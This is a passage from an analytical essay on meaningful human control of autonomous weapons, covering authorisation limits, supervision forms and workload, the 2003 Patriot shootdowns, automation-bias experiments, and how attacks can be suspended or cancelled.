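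The argument is convincing when the limits are tight enough. Suppose reconnaissance finds an air-defence radar in a quarry, with no civilians within two kilometres. Ten minutes later, a commander activates one munition for a quarter of an hour, with a search area covering only the quarry and a target profile restricted to that model of radar. The radar may move within the quarry, and the munition's software will determine when it strikes, but the commander knows what it will hit, roughly where and when, and what else is nearby. This is as much a decision on a particular attack as the staff's decision to bomb the compound. It is so close to choosing the target that, under some definitions, the weapon would no longer count as autonomous when used in this way.

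When the search area is 400 square kilometres and the period is six hours, the same wording covers a very different decision. McFarland, who defends autonomous control as a kind of human control, acknowledged in his post on the ICRC's blog that operators might be making only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and relying on software to apply them to individual targets. A policy on radars may be sensible, but it is more like a rule of engagement than a decision to destroy a particular radar, and armies don't usually treat their rules of engagement as a substitute for deciding on each attack.

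Sari gives this objection a legal basis, arguing that the duty to verify targets applies to the specific person or object under attack and not to a category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. He finds the same approach in court judgments. In the case on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, for instance, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. Sari concludes that users cannot complete verification at activation if the weapon has yet to find its target.

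This conclusion conflicts with the ICRC's view that people must make the whole legal assessment before activation. Under that view, a commander who cannot vouch for every possible strike at 06:00 may not activate the weapon. Sari's position leaves some verification until after activation, but he divides the work between operators and machines, so his argument does not by itself require a person to do it. A government could accept his argument and leave the final check to the weapon's software.

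Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further, arguing that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control when the weapon is in use. That seems too strict for the quarry, where a second look five minutes later would add little. The argument is much more persuasive for the six-hour search, in which the earlier input concerned radars in general. The decisive difference is whether the commander could, at activation, identify each object likely to trigger the weapon and explain why striking it would be lawful for as long as the authorisation lasts. If so, the commander has decided on attacks, even without knowing their order or exact times. Otherwise, the commander has given the weapon a general permission, and someone has to supply the missing judgement later or accept narrower limits now.

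### One activation, many weapons

Launching many weapons with a single decision makes this harder. A limit on the number of engagements may not help, depending on what counts as one weapon. The December 2025 draft refers to the engagements that autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously". If each munition counts as a separate weapon, a limit of one engagement per weapon restricts nothing, because a loitering munition can strike only once. A commander could launch 500 at once and still comply. To restrict the scale of an attack, the limit has to apply to the combined engagements of all the weapons that one decision activates.

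Weapons of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. The 46 per cent chance that at least one of the twelve strikes hits civilians holds if the risks are independent. The whole 5 per cent risk per strike could instead come from a flaw in the shared target profile that affects either every munition or none. The chance that at least one strike hits civilians is then only 5 per cent, but if one does, all twelve do. The expected number of such strikes is 0.6 in both cases. A commander who worries about a shared flaw could activate two munitions, find out what they hit, and only then decide on the other ten. This warns the enemy and takes up more time and staff attention than a single decision, but it tests the profile before the whole group depends on it.

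The members of a swarm exchange data and coordinate their actions. The ICRC points out that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single member, so users can predict their performance only as a range of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a swarm, and concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That conclusion may be too sweeping for a small swarm over open sea, but commanders still have good reason to set limits for the swarm as a whole, since they can learn little from testing one member about how fifty will behave together.

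The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets, or submunitions, sets a numerical limit in a related case. According to the ICRC, the conditions for exemption from the ban include having fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target object and to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The Convention does not apply to twelve separate loitering munitions, but it shows that states can agree on a number to limit how much one release can strike.

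### Weapons that wait

Mines are the extreme case of an ageing authorisation, because a mine may wait for months between its activation and its only engagement. For a 90 per cent chance that nothing relevant changes in 30 days, relevant changes would have to occur less than once every 285 days on average. Hardly any inhabited place changes that rarely, so a survey on the day of activation cannot justify a strike a month later.

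The law on mines therefore relies on other measures. The first were in the 1907 Hague Convention on automatic contact mines at sea, which requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The 1996 protocol on landmines requires users in some cases to fence and monitor minefields, and limits how long certain mines may function. Fencing and monitoring keep civilians out, which makes relevant changes less frequent, and the time limits shorten the period in which such changes can occur. Most states judged even these measures inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 to ban them.

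A modern weapon that waits for a long time could avoid some of these problems if it stayed inactive until someone activated it remotely. An army could place an anti-ship weapon on the seabed in March, and a commander with current information about nearby ships could activate it for two hours in June. The long wait would then come before the decision to activate the weapon instead of after it. This works only if the activation signal can reach the weapon. An army that expects jamming will be tempted to activate the weapon in March, or to program it to activate itself if it loses contact. In the second case, the enemy's jamming would determine when the weapon became active, and nobody would have assessed the ships passing at the time.

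## Supervising an attack under way

When a commander activates twelve munitions at 06:00 for six hours, nobody can foresee everything that will be near the radars at noon. A supervisor with a working data link can later make some of the judgements that were impossible at activation. To do so, the supervisor has to notice a change, understand what it means for the attack, decide whether to let the attack continue, and have the authority to act on that decision.

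Suppose again that refugees set up camp beside a radar at 10:00. To notice them, the supervisor needs a current picture of the ground around the radar, which a Harpy cannot provide. A display of each munition's position and remaining fuel would not show the camp. The supervisor must then recognise the tents as civilian and realise that a munition may soon strike the radar next to them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) uses the standard term for this, situational awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

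The decision is the proportionality assessment of Article 57, so the supervisor also has to know how much the radar matters to the operation. A sergeant who needs a colonel's permission to stop the strike must reach the colonel first. If the sergeant needs 40 seconds to notice the camp, 20 to understand the danger, 10 to decide and a minute to get permission, 130 seconds pass before anyone sends a stop command, which then needs time to take effect.

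### Approval, veto and watching

Supervision can take three forms. With approval, the weapon identifies a target and strikes only if the supervisor agrees. With a veto, the weapon notifies the supervisor of a target and strikes unless the supervisor objects within a set time. With monitoring, the weapon strikes without prior approval or notice, but the supervisor follows the attack and can halt it.

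The main difference is that a weapon that needs approval holds its fire if the supervisor does nothing, perhaps because of distraction, exhaustion or jamming, while a weapon whose supervisor has a veto or is watching goes on striking. A weapon that needs approval, such as a Harop with its operator, is not working autonomously, so a rule that required approval for every strike would in effect prohibit autonomous operation.

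The same equipment may allow more than one form of supervision. Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. A crew can therefore change from approval to a veto by switching modes. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

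Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, ranked and judged five levels of human control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for that year's expert talks.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
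| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Approval is level 3 and a veto is level 4, but watching has no clear place on this scale. The program selects and attacks targets by itself, as at level 5, yet someone can end the attack. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, uses an older ten-level scale. At one of its levels, the computer acts automatically and then has to inform the human. That level describes watching better, because the supervisor may learn of a strike only afterwards and can then affect only later ones.

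Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning ignores missing evidence, so an operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without looking around and seeing the wolf he is shooting at. In Sharkey's view, operators who only approve a computer's suggestions stop searching for contrary information, and a short veto period makes this worse. He adds that a veto undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, because the attack proceeds unless someone intervenes.

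Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly modify the five levels and would let the required level depend on the weapon's mission, where the army uses it and how it performs its tasks. This is more practical than accepting or rejecting each level in every case, provided there is evidence of how well people supervise under different conditions.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

However skilled, one supervisor can review the decisions of only a limited number of weapons. If *N* weapons each produce *q* decisions a minute, and each decision takes *s* seconds to review, the load on one supervisor is *N* × *q* × *s* / 60. At a load of 1, the supervisor is reviewing decisions all the time.

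Suppose each weapon raises one decision every five minutes (*q* = 0.2) and each review takes 20 seconds. Ten weapons give a load of 0.67, and twenty give 1.33. With twenty weapons, four decisions arrive each minute but the supervisor can finish only three, so the backlog keeps growing. After an hour, 60 decisions are waiting, and a new one waits 20 minutes for review.

Delays become serious before the load reaches 1 because decisions arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly *s* seconds, the average wait before a review begins is *s* × load / (2 × (1 − load)).

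| Weapons | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 0.67 | 20 seconds |
| 14 | 0.93 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | 1.33 | Grows without end |

These numbers are illustrative. Real rates would depend on the weapon, the terrain and how often harmless objects match the target profile. Decisions in combat also tend to come in bursts, which makes the waits longer than those in the table.

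The form of supervision determines who is harmed by an overload. When the supervisor must approve each strike, the weapons wait, so some targets escape and the attacker loses part of the military benefit. When strikes go ahead unless the supervisor vetoes them, at least one in four of the strikes proposed by twenty weapons would proceed without review, putting any civilians nearby at risk. A supervisor who watches has no queue of decisions but still has limited attention. Someone who looks at twenty video feeds in turn, for ten seconds each, leaves every feed unwatched for more than three minutes at a time.

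The load can be much higher than in these examples. Cummings and Guerlain reported that the US Navy foresaw launching up to 128 Tomahawk cruise missiles in a single strike, with operators able to redirect them in flight. If each missile required decisions at the rate assumed above, the load would be 8.5, so at least nine supervisors would be needed.

An army can reduce the load by launching fewer weapons or adding supervisors, but shortening the reviews takes the fewest resources. With ten-second reviews, twenty weapons produce a load of only 0.67, and the staffing looks adequate by this measure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in a recent conflict approved computer-generated targets after as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. Those reports are disputed, and they concern decision support systems. Kahn, Horowitz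 and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of operators of Israel's Lavender system having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

### Long periods with nothing to do

The twelve munitions in the running example create the opposite problem. If they strike one radar every half-hour and each review takes 20 seconds, the supervisor spends four minutes of the six hours reviewing strikes and the rest waiting. The supervisor still has to be alert when the refugees arrive.

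In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described a similar problem with Patriot crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of the time since the late 1970s, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to monitor an automated system attentively through long, uneventful periods. Operators who have lost track of what the system is doing take longer to detect a problem and to take effective control.

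Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, concludes that people often cannot usefully supervise systems in real time because the systems act too fast, act too slowly to hold people's attention, or act in parallel in large numbers. She proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients specify the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would work through a weapon's likely decisions in a simulation, slowed down or sped up to suit human thinking, and authorise its actions beforehand.

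Simulation of this kind would prepare supervisors well for any attack. But such a directive, like a decision at activation, cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw. For slow attacks, an army could instead use short shifts and a second sensor that alerts the supervisor when people enter the area around a target. That would reduce boredom, but the supervisor might come to assume that no alert means no civilians.

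### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews faced these problems in combat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft (a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18), killing three airmen.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, so it did not reply to the battery's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, complied with their rules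 of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The British board of inquiry considered the crew fully trained but criticised their training for teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their instructors had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

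After the first shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then created a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

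An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. His 2007 report attributed the crews' mistakes largely to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. The Army's own investigators had also criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and thought the system was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation.

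Sharkey cites the shootdowns as errors caused by demands for a fast veto, but such demands only partly explain them. The British summary describes a crew that had a minute, decided and launched, which resembles approving an attack more than vetoing one, although Hawley's account suggests that batteries were already using automatic mode. More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but so might narrower criteria or a wider view of the airspace. In the F/A-18 case, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the machine would do next.

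The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, said that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, not the war in which it was used. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine missiles while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries in place, Patriot could observe friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

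The board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful about operators and writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army later taught crews to query the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

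After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, and no more ballistic missiles came. But in Hawley's judgement the decision took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain permission.

### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot inquiries examined two disasters, so they cannot show how often supervisors accept a machine's mistakes. Experiments can measure this, although their tasks are simpler and no lives are at stake.

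Cummings and Guerlain tested an aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, gave them a printed table of missiles and targets, and asked them to choose a missile for a newly discovered target. Each student did the task once with the aid and once without it. The aid marked how well each of three candidate missiles fitted the target. For half of the students, its recommendation was wrong because it did not account for intelligence the students had received.

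Students decided significantly faster with the aid, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when its recommendation was wrong than when it was right, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.4 per cent of the time if the recommendation had no effect. The researchers cautioned that the test did not establish cause and effect, but still decided that the next prototype would display the available missiles without recommending one.

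Sharkey cites Cummings's Tomahawk research as evidence against approval. But the students in this experiment chose from a ranked set of options, which is closer to Sharkey's level 2, so the result supports his separate warning that people may simply take the first item on a ranked list. The students also chose which missile to use, not whether the target was lawful, so the result bears only indirectly on protecting civilians.

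Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and how much testing they said the adviser had undergone.

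People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. This pattern is a reason to be wary of short familiarisation courses for supervisors, although the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

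Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

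The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to reliability. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues point out that such distrust can also cause deaths. In their account, the Aegis combat system on the US cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

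Their result is encouraging for military training, but it does not prove that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the comparison group and took the test three years later. They also identified each aircraft themselves before seeing the advice, whereas a supervisor who approves strikes usually sees the weapon's proposal first. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. These errors probably matter most for someone watching an attack, since a munition that has not detected the refugees will not warn anyone about them.

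Omission may also be harder to prevent when the weapon is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has watched eleven correct strikes may therefore be less likely to catch a mistake in the twelfth. Experience in aviation also suggests that training does not fully eliminate the bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

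*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a civilian experiment on what happens when supervisors have almost nothing left to decide. In it, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on the group, an AI system left participants six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available, so it is unsurprising that people with one option were faster and more accurate than the others. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people with one option felt less knowledgeable and less morally responsible for crashes than those who had a choice. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

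Approving a strike resembles the one-option condition, so an operator might approve one without feeling the responsibility that their approval is supposed to guarantee. However, refusing a strike prevents the harm, whereas participants could not save the drone by rejecting every action, so operators may be more willing to refuse a strike than participants were to reject the AI's only option.

### When people are too slow to help

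Singapore and the United Kingdom argue that in air and missile defence a person may be too slow to improve safety. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, agrees that defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high degree of automation, because operators who tried to control each engagement could be overwhelmed. A supervisor's hesitation is dangerous here because any missile that gets through may kill people at the place under attack.

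The argument is sound for those systems, but it depends on conditions that most other autonomous weapons do not meet. Missile defences guard a fixed place, or a ship, against incoming objects. The defenders know their own position, can study the surrounding airspace beforehand and keep their own aircraft out of it. An incoming missile has no crew, and the attacker determines how little time the defenders have to respond. A munition that hunts for radars, by contrast, searches territory its users do not control, where people may live beside the target, and delaying a strike usually means missing a radar.

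Patriot shows that supervision has limits even when a weapon is used defensively. Many friendly aircraft were flying around a defended place, and one of them, an F/A-18, was mistakenly classified as a threat and shot down, killing its pilot. Commanders could still supervise at a slower pace than that of individual shots, by choosing when to use automatic mode, which routes aircraft should take, and how narrowly to define a threat. Similarly, a ship's captain can keep a gun out of automatic mode until an attack is likely.

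### Forms of supervision that the evidence supports

None of these experiments put trained crews in charge of real autonomous weapons, so any ranking of the three forms involves some inference. For attacks that leave time to think, the evidence favours approval before each strike, since the weapon then does not fire if the supervisor is overloaded or inattentive. Caution has military drawbacks, as the cadets' frequent rejection of correct advice suggests, but in an attack on radars the drawback is mostly a lost opportunity.

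Approval reduces the danger more when the supervisor has information that the weapon lacks. Suppose that 5 per cent of a weapon's proposed strikes would hit civilians, and that a supervisor with a separate video feed stops four in five of these. The risk per strike falls to 1 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve strikes hits civilians falls from about 46 to 11 per cent. A supervisor who sees only the radar signal that the weapon has already matched would probably approve the same mistakes, and the chance of hitting civilians at least once would stay at about 46 per cent.

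Sharkey's rejection of level 3 is therefore too broad. His objection applies to an operator who sees only a suggestion and a button to approve it. A supervisor who studies the area and forms a judgement before seeing the weapon's proposal does much of what Sharkey asks for at level 1. The West Point experiment followed this order, although it did not test whether the order mattered. Cummings and Guerlain's decision to show data without a recommendation follows similar reasoning. According to the Patriot inquiries, supervisors also need to practise with false alarms and to know exactly what each command will make the weapon do.

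Letting a weapon fire unless a supervisor vetoes it is defensible mainly for protecting a place or a ship against fast objects that would get through while the weapon waited for approval. Even then, someone should restrict automatic fire to periods of real danger and keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area. The evidence gives little support for allowing only a short time to veto strikes on ground targets, where a busy supervisor's silence would count as consent.

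A person who watches an attack with a general power to stop it can halt the remaining strikes after learning that one killed civilians, even without having reviewed any target beforehand. But watching is a poor way to catch a single change during a long, uneventful attack, and it gets worse as the number of feeds grows. It is adequate on its own when the commander's original assessment covers each likely strike, as with one munition searching an empty quarry for 15 minutes. With twelve munitions over inhabited country, an army that lacks the staff to approve each strike would do better to activate fewer munitions at a time or exclude the villages from the search area.

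## Suspending or cancelling an attack

A supervisor who sees refugees setting up camp beside a radar can protect them only if the right order to stop reaches the munition and takes effect before the strike. A suspended munition keeps circling with a live warhead, while one that destroys itself scatters fragments over whatever is below. Officials and treaty drafters nevertheless often use several words for stopping a weapon as if they were interchangeable.

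### Five kinds of stop

At the final session of the GGE on LAWS, the American delegation proposed one measure to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" and a separate one to "neutralize or deactivate" the weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. The group's December 2025 draft had mentioned only deactivation and automatic mechanisms such as self-destruction. The table shows what remains after each kind of stop and whether a person decides on it at the time.

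| Kind of stop | Effect | What remains | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Halts an attack that may resume | An armed weapon with limited fuel | A person, who must also decide whether to resume |
| Cancellation | Ends the attack for good | After launch, a weapon that still has to come down somewhere | A person |
| Diversion | Sends a weapon in flight elsewhere | A crash or explosion in another place, or a strike on another target | A person |
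| Deactivation | Switches off the weapon or its ability to engage | An object that may still contain explosive | A person, if it happens by command |
| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Destroys the weapon or makes it inoperable | Debris, or a dead munition that may still contain explosive | Nobody at the time, because people set the condition earlier |

Suspension is useful when a supervisor has doubts but no proof, as NATO's planners did about the Yugoslav convoy. A munition with 30 minutes of fuel left can circle for no longer than that, so someone has to decide within that time whether it should strike or come down elsewhere. Resuming the attack should require a new human order. If the attack resumes automatically when a timer runs out or the link fails, the suspension only delays the strike.

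The NATO pilot who noticed a church near a radar and steered the weapon into some woods diverted it to a place where it would probably harm nobody. Diversion works only if the operator knows of such a place within reach, and in a city there may be none. Operators can use the same controls to send a weapon to a new target, and Cummings and Guerlain tested an aid for doing this with Tomahawk missiles. Retargeting is a new attack, so the attacker has to verify the target and weigh the civilian harm again. The American term "redirect" covers both diversion and retargeting, even though retargeting may endanger different people.

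The word "deactivation" is ambiguous in another way. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, defines "self-deactivating" as making a munition inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A mine may take months to deactivate in this sense, whereas an operator's command to a gun may take effect within a second. The December draft joined the two with "and/or".

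Deactivating a munition that is already diving may do little to protect the people below. If the command stops the motor but leaves the warhead armed, the munition may hit the ground near its original target and explode. If the command disarms the warhead but leaves the guidance running, the munition will hit the target without exploding, which is much less dangerous but could still kill someone. A rule on deactivation would therefore have to specify which functions the command switches off.

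Amended Protocol II defines self-destruction and self-neutralisation as automatic. They can limit the danger when nobody can send an order, but they take effect wherever the weapon is when their triggering condition is met. A weapon set to self-destruct at noon may therefore kill people if it is over a market at that time instead of a desert.

### Whether the order arrives in time

The ICRC (2019) told the expert group that people who supervise an autonomous system need awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls to intervene. The supervisor needs time to notice the danger, decide what to do and get any necessary permission. The order then has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to respond, for instance by pulling out of its dive.

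The table gives hypothetical delays for two supervisors. The second is the sergeant from the earlier example, who has to ask a colonel for permission.

| Step | Supervisor with authority to stop | Supervisor who needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a sign of the change | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Recognise what it means | 6 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decide | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Obtain authority | 0 seconds | 60 seconds |
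| Transmit the order | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Weapon responds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| **Total** | **30 seconds** | **140 seconds** |

A stop works only if the total delay is shorter than the time to impact, which is the remaining distance divided by the weapon's speed. At 50 metres a second, a munition flies 1,500 metres in 30 seconds. The supervisor who has authority can stop it with ten seconds to spare if the refugees arrive when the munition is 2,000 metres from the radar, but not if it is already within 1,500 metres. For the sergeant, the limit is 7 kilometres. For a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second, the two limits are 7.5 and 35 kilometres.

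Authorising the sergeant to stop attacks would save a minute, or 3 kilometres of flight, without new equipment. Armies have good reason to let only senior officers order a strike, but outside missile defence that reason seldom applies to stopping one.

Designers can also give supervisors more time. Suppose a munition selects its target from 1,000 metres away, dives at once and hits 20 seconds later. A supervisor who starts checking the surroundings only when the munition selects its target, and needs 30 seconds in total, will always be too late. The munition could instead select its target from further away, or circle for half a minute after selecting it. The delay would matter little against a fixed radar that keeps transmitting, but a moving vehicle might escape.

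An order to stop an attack can be useful even if it takes effect after a delay. In the busy area described earlier, which averages one relevant change every two hours, an order that takes effect 30 seconds after a change is too late only for changes in the last 30 seconds before a strike. The chance of such a change is about 0.4 per cent. It rises to about 2 per cent with a 140-second delay and to 28 per cent with the 40-minute delay from the section on the UN text. These figures assume that the supervisor always notices the change within the stated delay, which the evidence on boredom and overload makes doubtful.

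They also assume that the weapon does not cause the changes, which is wrong for surrender. A soldier may raise both hands because a munition has just come into view, so the change is likely to occur in the last few seconds, when a supervisor is least able to stop the attack. A family may run towards the next target because the previous strike frightened them. A delay that is tolerable for attacks on fixed radars may therefore be far too long for attacks on people.

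A stop order also has to work on enough of the weapons. If nine munitions are still in the air and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and obeying the order, the chance that all nine stop is only 63 per cent, assuming the failures are independent. Without confirmation, a supervisor cannot tell which munitions are still searching. Each weapon should therefore send back an acknowledgement, and the supervisor needs enough time to repeat an order that fails.

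### What "timely" would have to state

The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" in the clause on deactivation. Its delegate told the final session that the law of war "does not abstractly impose time limits" on how long weapon systems operate. The delegation suggested instead that states neutralise or deactivate a weapon, as far as feasible, when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated.

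No treaty sets a general limit in minutes, as the delegate said, but the duty to cancel an attack has an implied deadline because a strike cannot be cancelled after it has happened. The American alternative also does not help in the case of the refugees. The enemy radar is still working when they arrive, so the munition still serves its military purpose and the proposed test would not require switching it off. The separate American measure on cancelling engagements would cover the case, but only "to the extent feasible", and the delegate said that both kinds of measure are sometimes not feasible.

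Whether stopping an attack is feasible depends partly on what equipment an army has bought. Pakistan's delegate made a related point by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. An officer who sees refugees arrive and immediately orders a stop has shown great care, but the order does not protect them if the munition has no receiver.

Finland objected to an Irish proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation" of a weapon. The Finnish delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. Norway replied to similar criticism from Singapore that the wording did not demand constant control. It took the wording to mean that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that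 moment. The Irish phrase cannot be applied literally, given Finland's objection, but drafters could solve this by requiring control up to the point of no return and obliging armies to establish where that point lies.

The Finnish delegate added that on-board systems can abort an attack at any stage. A Harpy does something like this when it breaks off its dive because the radar has gone silent. Such a function can act in the last seconds, when a human order would come too late, and a camera that detected people beside a tank could make it more useful. But the munition would abort only for changes that its sensors can measure and its designers anticipated, so it would not abort over doubts like NATO's about the length of a convoy.

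A usable definition of "timely" would have to specify both the event that the stop must precede, such as the next engagement, and when the clock starts. If the clock starts when the supervisor sends the order, an army with excellent radios could meet the standard even if its chain of command takes an hour to decide. Starting the clock when the refugees arrive would cover the whole process, but testing the standard would then require exercises with real crews.

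It would help to measure the time people take separately from the time the equipment takes. In the 30-second example, people take 20 seconds and the equipment takes ten. Engineers could test a requirement that at least 99 in 100 munitions break off within ten seconds of an order, under the jamming that the army expects, unless they are already within 500 metres of the target. Exercises could then show whether crews can notice, recognise and decide within 20 seconds. A ship's gun or a sea mine would have different figures, but those could also be checked.

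### Weapons that people can and cannot recall

Even a weapon that an operator can recall has a final period in which no order can stop the attack. The distinction that public descriptions usually draw between weapons that can and cannot be recalled is therefore one of degree. The table compares weapons already mentioned as examples, using information from manufacturers and other public sources.

| Weapon | What a person can do after firing or launch | Period beyond recall |
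|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Stop further fire | Flight time of the rounds already fired, usually seconds |
| Patriot interceptor | Abort the missile in flight | Last part of a short flight |
| Harop with an operator | Move the search, suspend, abort the dive | Last moments of the dive, or everything after the link fails |
| Tomahawk able to receive new orders | Redirect the missile | Last part of the flight |
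| Artillery shell | Nothing | Whole flight, usually a minute or two |
| Harpy working alone | Nothing | Whole flight, up to nine hours |
| Landmine | Clear it by hand | Potentially months or years |

Nobody can recall an artillery shell or a Harpy loitering munition operating autonomously. The shell is beyond recall for a minute or two and the Harpy for hours, so how long a weapon is beyond recall is a better guide to the risk than how the weapon is labelled.

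Guns on ships and vehicles are the easiest weapons to stop. The operator often sits close to the gun and may control it through a cable, which jammers can't block. Suspending fire also doesn't leave an armed munition in the air that could run out of fuel over a populated area.

The ability to recall a weapon at long range has drawbacks. Radio transmissions may reveal where the operator is, and the equipment adds weight and expense. An enemy who could imitate the stop command could call off every attack, so the weapon needs a way to check that the order is genuine. This check may lengthen transmissions and add another source of failure.

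These drawbacks explain why some armed forces prefer weapons without a communications link, but they do not apply equally everywhere. When attacking near civilians, an army that faces no serious jamming has little reason to choose a long-range munition that it cannot recall.

### When the link fails

The loss of a data link can remove two of the conditions that the ICRC identified in 2019, because the supervisor may lose both the picture of the target and the means to send an order. Sometimes only one fails. If the video stops but commands still get through, the supervisor can still suspend the attack but can no longer see whether refugees have arrived. If only the command channel fails, the supervisor may see refugees arrive but be unable to suspend the attack.

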